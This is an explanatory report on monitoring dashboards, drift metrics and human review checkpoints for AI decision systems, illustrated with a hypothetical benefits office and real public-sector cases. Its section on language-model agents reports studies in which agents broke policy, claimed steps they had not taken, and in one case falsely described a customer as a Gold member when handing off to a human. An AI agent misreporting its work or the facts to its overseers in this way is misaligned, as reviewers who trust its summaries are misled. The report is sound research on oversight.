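# Monitoring Dashboards and Human Review Checkpoints in Deployed AI Decision Systems

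## What are monitoring dashboards and human checkpoints for?

Public bodies, banks, employers and hospitals use AI models to score, sort or decide individual cases, such as benefit claims, loan and job applications, and medical scans. The models still make mistakes after launch, and organisations rely on two main safeguards to catch them. A *monitoring dashboard* is a regularly updated display of measurements of a system in use, usually with alarms attached. A *checkpoint* is a defined point at which a named person must approve, change or stop something before the process goes on. Dashboards help staff find faults that affect many cases, while checkpoints mostly give someone the chance to correct an individual case.

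Monitoring dashboards and human checkpoints are both older than modern AI. For decades, lenders have compared new applicants' credit scores with those of the earlier borrowers used to build the scoring formula, and by 2008 software developers were making monitoring a routine part of running a product, as Rao, Keller and colleagues recount in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). Human checkpoints come more from factories and aircraft, where people began supervising machines that did work they had once done by hand.

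### From claim to appeal

A *decision system* is a model together with the data feeds, rules, software and staff that turn its output into a decision about a case. The model is often a small part of the system. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, traces much of the operational risk to everything around the model, such as data dependencies, configuration and the people and programs that use its output.

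A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month. Data about each claim come from the claimant's form, payroll records, an address register and the office's own files. A model turns these data into a score, which estimates the chance that the claim is ineligible. The office has chosen two thresholds that divide the scores into three bands, and a rule assigns an action to each band.

| Band | Share of claims | Claims a month | Action |
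|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5,000 | The system pays automatically |
| Middle | 30% | 3,000 | The system pays automatically |
| High | 20% | 2,000 | A person decides |

A *referral* sends a high-band claim to a person instead of letting the system settle it, and the *reviewer* is the person who acts at the checkpoint. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that departs from the model's output, such as paying a claim that the model scored as probably ineligible. The claimant may appeal the decision, and months later a tribunal ruling or a corrected payroll record may settle whether the claimant was entitled to the money. The *outcome label* is that later-established answer, which the office can use to score the model's output. Labels arrive unevenly, because claimants have a reason to appeal a wrongful refusal but not a wrongful payment.

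Suppose the model's output is wrong in 5% of all claims, or 500 a month. Some are eligible claims in the high band, whose claimants may lose money they are due. The rest are ineligible claims in the low and middle bands, which the office pays. The 5% figure does not show how many there are of each. If the errors were spread evenly across all claims, 400 of the 500 would be among the 8,000 that the system pays automatically, and only the other 100 would reach a reviewer who could correct them.

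*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates four steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The score is a prediction and should be checked for accuracy. "Probably refuse" is a recommendation, which needs proper grounds. The reviewer's refusal is a decision, and it may come from judgement or from reflex. Stopping the payment is the execution, and what matters there is whether anyone had the authority to do it and whether they can undo it. For the 8,000 claims in the lower bands, nobody reviews the prediction before the payment is made.

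The same score can also lead to very different actions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department says that staff will make all decisions. The department had said in a written answer of 22 October, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A file check is milder for a claimant than a fraud investigation, but it can still cause stress, which is among the concerns listed in the press report.

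### Why testing before launch is not enough

Before launch, the office would have tested the model on past claims whose right answers it already knew. Such tests find real problems but can miss others, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check, a model that selected social assistance applications for closer checking by an employee. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points and the city trained it on historical data. Tests revealed bias, and the city revised the model. Some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city dropped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of a press investigation.

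A test also covers only one moment. It can supply a *baseline*, the reference period or dataset with which staff compare current measurements, but conditions change afterwards. *Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct answers. At the benefits office, the inputs change when a large employer closes and the claims that follow show more irregular earnings. The outputs change when the high band grows from 20% of claims to 26%, which means 2,600 referrals for the same reviewers. The relation between the two changes when parliament lowers the savings limit, and a form that used to describe an eligible claimant now describes an ineligible one. In this last case, the forms and scores can look the same as before even though more of the scores are wrong.

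Data feeds also break. If a payroll file arrives incomplete and the software reads the blanks as zero income, the model still returns a score for every claim. Naveed and colleagues call such faults silent failures, in which the system stays available, its responses are technically valid, and no error message appears.

A British case shows the damage a bad data feed can do when an organisation acts on it at scale. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, matched Home Office travel records with Child Benefit claims to find families who had moved abroad. The system used no learned model, but it led from feed to flag to action in the same way. After a pilot in 2024, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, which began in August 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The travel records included airline bookings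 that nobody had used. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that one family had stayed behind because a child had a seizure at the departure gate.

An employment check might have exposed many of these errors, since someone who has a job in Britain has probably not emigrated. The Treasury Select Committee found that HMRC removed its employment checks when it expanded the scheme, and the Public Accounts Committee repeats this finding. The pilot had therefore tested a different system from the one that went live.

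Estimates of the harm differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that the first rollout saved £60 million and that HMRC suspended payments to over 8,000 genuine claimants without warning. The Detail reports about 13,700 wrongful suspensions out of 23,800, with 9,600 claimants ineligible and 500 cases unresolved. Even the lower count is about a third of the enquiries. HMRC began to improve the process within two to four weeks after problems emerged. The auditors' recommendations for future schemes include making sure that HMRC can monitor what claimants go through.

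The way staff use a system can also change over time. A 2018 study cited by Darapaneni and colleagues found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their old habits. Reviewers may also move in the opposite direction, towards *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong. Experiments have found this bias in both specialists and novices. Reviewers can also defer to the model out of fear, because they have to answer personally for overriding it if they turn out to be mistaken. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives this as one reason operators leave recommendations alone. Testing the model by itself doesn't reveal any of these behaviours, because the test doesn't include the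 people who use it.

### Patterns and single cases

Suppose the payroll feed loses one employer's records. Its workers have declared their wages, but the feed shows none, and the mismatch pushes 300 eligible claims into the high band. Referrals rise from 2,000 to 2,300. The dashboard shows the high band's share rising from 20% to 23%, and a breakdown by employer shows where the extra claims come from. No chart can establish whether a particular worker is entitled to benefit, but a reviewer can do so by opening the claim and finding the payslips.

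An individual reviewer has little chance of noticing the pattern. If ten reviewers share the work equally, each receives 230 claims that month, and about 30 of them come from this employer, scattered among the others. A careful reviewer might pay all 30 correctly without learning that colleagues were doing the same, and the feed would stay broken.

The two safeguards also give people different powers. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist judges that one AI output is a risk to the patient, overrides it and changes the report. Dashboards summarise trends for a clinical safety officer, who looks for emerging patterns. A governance committee can then limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it. The benefits office needs the same division of labour, with reviewers correcting claims and someone with authority over the system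 repairing the feed or stopping the automatic payments.

Some errors escape both the dashboard and the human checkpoint. An ineligible claim in the low band is paid automatically, so no reviewer sees it. If the model has made that kind of mistake at a steady rate since launch, the mistake is part of the baseline and the dashboard shows no change. To find it, somebody has to check a sample of automatically paid claims by hand.

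### In, on and over the loop

Discussions of human control usually describe people's roles by their position relative to a "loop". A person *in the loop* approves each decision, as the reviewer of a high-band claim does. A person *on the loop* watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, like a duty manager who can halt the day's payments. A person *over the loop* sets the aims and reviews the totals, like the benefits office director who chose the thresholds and reads the quarterly figures. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a typical failure in each role. People in the loop start to rubber-stamp decisions when volume is high, people on the loop become less vigilant over time, and people over the loop learn late about harm to individuals because they read only totals.

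Usage of these terms varies. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC), treats "on the loop" and "over the loop" as the same thing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in the loop" from "on the loop" by whether a decision would be issued if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop (a gate) if the decision requires their action, even if their sign-off is routine, and on the loop (a switch) if the decision would be issued anyway, as when someone watches a dashboard and can intervene.

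The test is useful because it catches changes that don't appear on an organisation chart. Suppose the benefits office, to clear a backlog, has its software refuse any high-band claim that no reviewer has opened within ten days. The reviewers keep their screens and job titles, but their role has changed from gate to switch. In a busy month, the software could now refuse claims that no one has considered.

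The phrase "human in the loop" implies several jobs at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human responses become training material. A reviewer at the benefits office may have all three jobs, and they conflict. For example, if reviewers defer to the model and the office then retrains it on their decisions, the model's errors enter the training data as confirmed answers.

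*Humanwashing* (2026) proposes dropping the loop metaphor. In a robotic control loop, sensors report the effect of each action back to the controller, and the paper finds no such feedback in decision systems. The objection fits the benefits office fairly well. When a claimant is wrongly refused and does not appeal, the office gets no feedback, so it has a loop only if it collects outcome labels itself.

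A reviewer's position in the decision process determines little about what they actually do. The Australian Government's *Key terms* expects a human in the loop to review inputs and outputs and make the final decision, which involves more than signing off. A *nominal review* exists on paper but has no real influence on the decision. In a *meaningful review*, the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the decision, and uses them. Legal duties can depend on which kind of review takes place.

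Human review at Poland's employment service was nominal. Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the power to override it. According to EDPS, the advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An organisation can check whether its own review is nominal by using a *seeded test case*, a case with a known right answer placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch the error. The benefits office might add 20 invented claims with high scores and documents that plainly prove eligibility. If the reviewers refuse most of them, the review is nominal.

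## What does a monitoring dashboard track?

A monitoring dashboard covers all of the decision system except the people at a checkpoint, who are checked with seeded test cases. Much of what it tracks lies outside the model. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, model output, agent steps, serving infrastructure, and the application in which people use the output. A fault in one layer can first show up in another. If the benefits office watched only its model's scores, a broken payroll feed and a real rise in ineligible claims could produce the same chart.

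For each layer, the office has to choose a property, a signal and a metric. The property is what staff want to know, such as whether the payroll data are complete. The signal is the raw evidence, here the payroll fields as they arrive. The metric is a number that staff calculate from the signal, such as the percentage of claims with no payroll record. Often staff cannot measure the property that matters. On the day of the claim, for example, they cannot measure whether the model's output is right, only whether its scores look like last month's.

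### Data preparation

A monitoring dashboard first tracks missing, malformed and stale data. Software can count blank fields, reject impossible values such as a birth date in the future, and record the age of the newest payroll file. These checks need only the incoming data and a set of rules, so the results are ready the same day.

Rules miss values that are wrong but possible. Suppose a payroll company starts sending annual pay in a field that used to hold monthly pay. The field still contains a number in the right format, but someone on £1,500 a month now appears to earn £18,000 a month. The office would notice if its dashboard compared current pay with the baseline, because the median for that company's employees would have jumped. Such comparisons measure input drift, and statisticians have devised several ways to make them.

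A dashboard can show that a model's inputs have shifted without showing why. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Visits from younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a software change may have corrupted the data, which then needs repair. The chart looks the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to consult error logs and the marketing calendar to tell them apart.

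### Model output

The easiest measurement of the model itself is the distribution of its scores, such as the share of claims in each band. It needs no outcome labels, so it cannot show whether the scores are right.

Error rates can, once labels exist. Suppose the office eventually learns the right answer to every claim from one month and, as before, the 500 errors are spread evenly. A "positive" is a claim that the model places in the high band.

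| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Low or middle band | 400 | 7,600 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,300 | 7,700 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all claims that the model gets right, here 9,500 out of 10,000, or 95%. Two other rates separate the kinds of mistake:

False positive rate = eligible claims in the high band ÷ all eligible claims = 100 ÷ 7,700 = 1.3%

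False negative rate = ineligible claims outside the high band ÷ all ineligible claims = 400 ÷ 2,300 = 17.4%

A model with 95% accuracy can miss more than one in six ineligible claims. Accuracy would also be 95% in a month with 400 false positives and 100 false negatives, but 400 eligible people instead of 100 would then face a review and perhaps a wrongful refusal. An office that tracks only accuracy could not tell the two months apart.

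In practice the labels are incomplete. Reviewers' decisions provide provisional labels for the 2,000 high-band claims, though a reviewer who just follows the model will confirm its mistakes. For the 8,000 claims that the system pays automatically, staff have to check a random sample. If they check 400 and find 20 ineligible, the best estimate is that 5% of the 8,000, or 400 claims, are ineligible. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 230 to 570 claims, so a rise from 400 missed claims to 500 could easily go unnoticed for a month or two.

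The office also needs to know whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. A model is *well calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies: among claims with a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to be ineligible. In symbols, P(ineligible | score = s) = s for every score s. A common summary groups the claims by score, compares the average score in each group with the share that proved ineligible, and weights the gaps by the size of the group:

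Calibration error = sum over groups of (share of claims) × |average score − observed share ineligible|

Suppose the average score is 2% in the low band, 16% in the middle band and 85% in the high band, while the observed shares are 2%, 10% and 95%. The calibration error is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The average score across all claims is 22.8%, and 23% of claims prove ineligible, so comparing only the overall figures would show a gap of just 0.2 percentage points. If the director sent all 3,000 middle-band claims to reviewers, she would expect 480 ineligible claims based on the scores, but the reviewers would find 300.

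### Differences between groups

Leest and colleagues point out that failures often sit in a small part of the data, where overall metrics do not show them. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claims come from people with more than one employer, and 400 of these are eligible. The model places 60 of the 400 in the high band, a false positive rate of 15%. Among the other 7,300 eligible claims, it does this 40 times, a rate of 0.5%. People with several jobs make 5% of the claims but account for 60% of the false positives, while overall accuracy stays at 95%. Accuracy within the group is 84%, since the model also misses 20 of the group's 100 ineligible claims, and even that figure does not look alarming until someone separates false positives from false negatives.

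The remedy is to calculate each metric for each group. The hospital platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports performance and calibration by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and scan protocol. It also tracks how well the data represent each group, which matters because small groups yield few labels. A random sample of 400 automatically paid claims would include only about 18 from people with several employers, so the office would have to sample that group more heavily or wait many months for a usable estimate.

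Which gap should the dashboard show? Different measures of fairness can conflict. *Precision* is the share of high-band claims that really are ineligible, 95% at the benefits office. For a group in which a share p of claims is ineligible, the definitions imply:

False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, but ineligible claims are more common in one of them, that group must have the higher false positive rate unless precision is perfect. Equalizing the false positive rates would then make the groups differ in precision or false negative rate. An office therefore has to decide which difference does the most harm, and a dashboard that shows a single fairness score would hide that choice.

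In February 2024, an internal analysis by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) covered a machine learning system that vets Universal Credit payments for possible fraud. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found statistically significant disparities in both referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. Referral rates are easy to compare because they need no labels, but they are ambiguous. One group may have more referrals because it has more ineligible claims, because the model makes more mistakes about it, or both. In a large system, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap and the error rates behind it are more informative.

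DWP has also published a fairness assessment of a real model that closely resembles the invented office's. The *Universal Credit Advances Model* is a classifier that assesses the fraud risk of requests for an advance, which tides a claimant over until the first full payment. DWP made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. In the assessment, DWP weighs the statistics alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards around the model, and how long people wait for their money after a referral. That wait belongs on a dashboard too, because a referral can harm someone who needs an advance to pay this week's bills, even if they are eventually paid in full.

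### Language models and agents

Suppose the benefits office adds a language model that summarises each high-band file for the reviewer. A summary has no single right answer, so instead of the usual false positive rate, the office can measure *faithfulness*, which is whether the source supports each statement. The signal is the file together with its summary, and a simple metric is the share of sampled summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement.

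*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. One clinician complained that a note was nearly perfect except that it recorded the psychiatric problems of the patient's father as the patient's own. Of the 107 comments that clinicians sent over three months, eight concerned confusion about who had said what. The developers rewrote the model's instructions and changed the speech recognition provider.

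For systems that search a collection of documents before they write, Naveed and colleagues recommend measuring the search separately from the writing, because a poor answer may come from a missing document or from misuse of the right one. Policy violations also need their own metric, because a letter that faithfully reports a claimant's savings can still misstate the savings limit or disclose somebody else's data.

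An *agent* is a program in which a language model plans steps and calls software tools, for instance to look up a record, send a request or change an entry. For agents, the dashboard also tracks the *trace*, a log of each step and what the tools returned, because the final result can look fine even when the agent has repeated steps without making progress, called tools it did not need, or broken a rule.

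Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, turned this problem into a set of measurements. They gave three language models simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. A standard benchmark scored whether each task ended in the right state. GPT-5, one of the three models under test, also acted as the judge for all of them. It read the full traces and checked, among other things:

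- policy compliance: whether the agent's actions followed the rules
- policy faithfulness: whether what it told the customer about the rules was true
- execution consistency: whether it had done what it claimed to have done
- data faithfulness: whether it correctly reported what the tools returned

Two further checks covered the customer's stated wishes and direct questions. Each check scored 1 or 0, and the researchers multiplied the benchmark's score by all six check scores, so one violation turned a success into a failure. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and type of task. GPT-5's success rate on the shop tasks fell from 79% to 58%.

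One of the failures shows how an automated summary can mislead a human reviewer. A simulated customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The agent still received full marks on the benchmark, because it had checked the account and left the database unchanged. A colleague who trusted the summary might well have paid compensation that the customer was not due.

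Violation percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a violation. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 traces with a perfect score, or 83%, contained at least one procedural violation. In 128 of the 140 traces from the tested model, the model sent text to the user and called a tool in the same message, which broke the protocol but may have harmed nobody. Eleven times, it did sums in the text instead of using the required calculator, which is more worrying when the sum is a refund. A dashboard that counts all violations equally would make the calculator violations hard to notice among the far more frequent messaging violations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their all-or-nothing score has the same weakness.

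Cao and colleagues also checked their judge by reviewing 131 airline cases it had flagged, and they confirmed 124 of them. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but it gives little information about the violations it missed. Both studies tested models that have since been surpassed, so their percentages are poor estimates of how often current agents go wrong. The studies are better evidence that a score for the final result can miss a bad step.

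### Serving infrastructure

The computers that run the model need monitoring like any other service. Dashboards mainly track their speed, availability and cost, using timestamps and error logs. *Latency* is the time between a request and its answer. An average can hide slow responses to a minority of requests, so engineers usually report percentiles as well. In the medical system that Shah and colleagues describe, the slowest stage took a median of 5.9 seconds, but one run in twenty took 16.3 seconds or more.

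Retries can hide errors. During tests of that system, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit at least one error. The software tried again and recovered from 94.2% of these, which brought the completion rate to 99.6%. A dashboard that showed only completions would look almost the same if the errors doubled. The benefits office could have a worse version of this problem. If its software scores a claim without payroll data whenever the payroll service responds too slowly, the delay causes an unreported error in the score.

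Such faults can degrade a model's answers even when the model hasn't changed. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic began sending 0.8% of requests for one of its Claude models to the wrong type of server, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A routine change to how it distributed traffic then raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with the first. Users had complained since early August, but the company's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

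The share of requests affected was a misleading measure of how many people were affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. For the same reason, a benefits office should count affected claimants as well as affected transactions.

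### Complaints, appeals and other results

The last layer covers what claimants experience. Useful metrics include the time from claim to payment, complaints per 1,000 claims, and the number and outcome of appeals. These can reveal failures that don't show up in any earlier layer, such as a refusal letter so confusing that eligible people give up.

Appeal figures are hard to interpret because few people appeal. Suppose the office refuses 1,900 claims, 95 claimants appeal and 38 win. The success rate is 40% of appeals but only 2% of refusals. Neither figure is the error rate, because the 40% covers only people who thought they had a case, and using the 2% would mean assuming that everyone who did not appeal was correctly refused. If the tribunal is right, the office wrongly refused at least 38 people. Only a check of refusals that were not appealed can show how many others there were.

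User feedback has similar problems. Complaints are better at revealing that a kind of problem exists than at showing how common it is. Among 107 comments on the medical system, the share that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. Shah and colleagues see this as consistent with their fixes having worked. The fixes may have worked, but a share of comments is not an error rate, and it can also fall because clinicians tire of reporting the same fault. A participant in a workshop held by Rao and colleagues warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

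### Six purposes of monitoring

The five layers describe where to measure. NIST AI 800-4, a publication by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead sorts monitoring by purpose. The benefits office examples are this report's additions.

| Category | What staff want to know | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Error rates and calibration |
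| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Scoring time and retries |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Whether claimants understand refusal letters |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Signs that fraudsters are testing which answers keep a score low |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and guidelines? | Share of refusals sent with written reasons |
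| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects on people's lives? | Whether eligible people stop claiming |

NIST staff drafted the list of categories after reading 23 papers, and three language models proposed their own categories from the abstracts. In April and May 2025, the staff held three workshops: one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees who criticised the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements into the revised categories. The team also expanded the reading list to 87 papers and sorted their contents in the same way.

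Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the literature and had the widest range of unsolved problems. Participants wanted to know who was using their systems and how the systems changed people's behaviour. Rao and colleagues infer that this kind of monitoring may be relatively underexplored. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on counts of remarks and excerpts, not a survey of what organisations monitor, and their work is mainly about generative AI. The review by Naveed and colleagues is consistent with this inference, since it found that human feedback was rarely used as a signal.

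The gap is serious for an office with checkpoints, because model metrics don't measure whether reviewers still read the files, and the office has to track that separately.

### A one-page dashboard

A dashboard works only if somebody looks at it, which is a good reason to keep it to one page. The one-page example below is for the benefits office. In the month shown, a payroll company changed how it reports second jobs, and 40 more eligible claims from people with several employers moved from the middle band to the high band.

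| Layer | Measurement | Usual | This month | When known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Claims with no payroll record | 2.0% | 2.0% | Same day |
| Data | Age of newest payroll file | 1 day | 1 day | Same day |
| Model | Claims in the high band | 20.0% | 20.4% | Same day |
| Model | Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.6% | After reviews and sample checks |
| Model | False negative rate | 17.4% | 17.4% | After sample checks |
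| Model | False positive rate, everyone | 1.3% | 1.8% | After reviews and sample checks |
| Model | False positive rate, several employers | 15% | 25% | After reviews and sample checks |
| Model | Calibration error | 3.8 points | 3.4 points | After reviews and sample checks |
| Language model | Sampled summaries with an unsupported statement | 2% | 2% | Weekly |
| Serving | Slowest 5% of scorings take at least | 4 seconds | 4 seconds | Same day |
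| Serving | Scorings that needed a retry | 0.5% | 0.5% | Same day |
| Results | Median wait for eligible claimants after referral | 12 days | 13 days | Weeks later |
| Results | Complaints per 1,000 claims | 6 | 7 | Weeks later |
| Results | Successful appeals per 1,000 refusals | 20 | Not yet known | Months later |

Most of the page looks normal. The payroll records are present and recent, and accuracy has fallen by less than half a point. Calibration has improved because the model used to underestimate the share of high-band claims that were ineligible, and the 40 eligible claims added to the band have brought that share closer to the model's scores. Only the row for people with several employers clearly shows what has happened, because one in four of their eligible claims is now in the high band.

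The dashboard has a row for employment pattern because someone thought to include it. Employment pattern is not a protected characteristic like age or disability, so a dashboard built only around legal categories would have missed the problem. An office can start with the groups that the law names and add those whose data are unusual, such as people with several jobs or a recent change of address. It cannot list every group in advance, so it also needs staff who read complaints and look for what they have in common. The office decides separately how far each number may move before it sets off an alarm.

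The "when known" column matters as much as the numbers, because the measurements available the same day mostly concern the data and the system, while those that show harm to claimants arrive last.

### Has anyone tested whether dashboards work?

Monitoring tools are seldom evaluated in real use. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented a monitoring approach or tool. Forty-five of these offered no formal evaluation. Another 24 reported tests offline or in controlled settings; two of these were user studies, and the rest used datasets. The remaining nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

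The type of source explains much of this. Of the 94, 39 are tool websites, and 42 of the 45 unevaluated approaches come from outside academic publishing, while eight of the nine live evaluations come from academic publications. Vendors tend to report scale instead of evaluations. One says its product has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, which shows that customers use it but not whether it finds their problems.

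The evidence is weakest for generative AI systems, which are the newest. Of the 50 sources that cover them, 46 are non-academic and 33 are tool websites. Many of these tools rely on language models as judges, and Naveed and colleagues think the reliability of these judges has been weakly evaluated across models, subject areas and changing conditions.

Coverage is also patchy. No source covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Most focus on model output, and serving infrastructure is covered least. Only two sources cover changes in the relation between inputs and correct answers, the kind of drift that a new savings limit would cause at the benefits office. The most commonly reported difficulty, in 31 sources, is tracing a fault to its origin, which is hard when monitoring covers only part of the system.

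Some simple measurements, such as a count of blank payroll fields, do not need a controlled trial to show that they work. Broader claims remain untested, namely that a dashboard catches most serious failures, catches them early enough, and leads staff to make better decisions. Existing evaluations mostly measure technical detection and speed, and provide little evidence about how dashboards affect the people who use them or the organisation's results.

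Many organisations may not yet have planned any monitoring, let alone chosen what a dashboard should track. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, in which only 9% of the tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

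## How can a dashboard detect failure before outcomes are known?

The most informative rows on a dashboard, which show the outcomes of decisions, are the last to fill in. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender finds out about a default months after it approves the loan, and a bank may confirm that a payment was fraudulent only after an investigation or a customer's complaint. If the benefits office waits six months for tribunal rulings and corrected payroll records, its model scores another 60,000 claims before staff know how well it did on the first 10,000.

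The earliest labels are also a poor sample of the rest. Three months after a lender issues a batch of loans, only those whose borrowers defaulted quickly or repaid early have a final outcome. Leest and colleagues had this problem with data from the US company LendingClub, because recent loans appear in the dataset only if they ended early. To limit the bias, they drew their test batches from the first 24 months of the evaluation period.

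Some cases never get a label. When a lender refuses an applicant, there is no loan to repay, so the lender can count the defaults among the people it approved but not the refused applicants who would have paid. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label. The benefits office can still label the claims it refuses, because eligibility depends on the claimant's circumstances on the day of the claim, which staff can check afterward.

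### Changed claims and changed rules

Until labels arrive, a dashboard can use only inputs and scores, and some failures leave no trace in either. Let x be the information about a claim and y the right answer. Then:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is the frequency of such claims, and P(y | x) is the probability that a claim with that information is ineligible. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) call a change in P(x) alone *virtual drift* and a change in P(y | x) alone *real drift*.

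Virtual drift can change the error rate even though the learned rule is as good as it was. The office's model is wrong about 16% of claims from people with several employers and 4.4% of all others. If the first group grows from 500 claims a month to 2,000, total errors rise from 500 to about 674. The increase comes from receiving more of the claims that the model handles badly, not from any change in eligibility. If the group shrank, the error rate would fall.

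Real drift can make the learned rule wrong, though not every change does. If the chance that a certain kind of claim is ineligible rises from 5% to 8%, paying it is still more likely to be correct. But suppose a lower savings limit makes 200 claims a month ineligible, and the model still places them in the low and middle bands. Errors then rise from 500 to 700 a month, with no change in the forms or scores. Tan and colleagues accept that nobody can detect this pure kind of real drift without labels. The office can learn about the new limit by reading the law, but most changes of this sort come without an announcement.

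### The population stability index

Most label-free checks therefore look for changes in inputs or scores. In credit scoring, the most common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI):

PSI = sum over bands of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every band that changes adds to the total. Suppose the office's bands move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30:

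| Band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(current ÷ baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | | | | | 0.063 |

A dashboard that used the customary warning line of 0.1 would show no warning, even though high-band claims have risen by half, from 2,000 to 3,000, and each needs a reviewer. With the middle band unchanged, the high band would have to reach nearly 33% of claims before the index passed 0.1. Even if the high band doubled from 20% to 40%, the index would be 0.24, just under the customary line for serious action.

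*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 textbook on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. Other guides use different thresholds. For example, *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts "significant change" at 0.2.

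The larger problem is that the thresholds ignore sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated an unchanged population with 50 cases in ten equal bands, and the index passed 0.25 in 24% of simulations. When they simulated a real shift with a true value of 0.1, the index passed 0.25 in 55% of simulations with 50 cases and in 0.03% with 500. A true value of 0.1 arguably should not trigger a rebuild, so the low rate with 500 cases is not a failure, but the recommendation for the same shift still depended on the number of cases.

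Statisticians can correct for this. In large samples from an unchanged population, n × PSI follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bands. With three bands, this product exceeds 6.0 only 5% of the time. The benefits office's value is 10,000 × 0.063, or about 630, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The index also has limitations that no cut-off can fix. It is 0.063 whether the band shares move from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 or back again, so it does not show whether reviewers are about to get more work or less. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out that the index becomes infinite when a band is empty in only one of the two periods. A dashboard should show the band shares next to the index.

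### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

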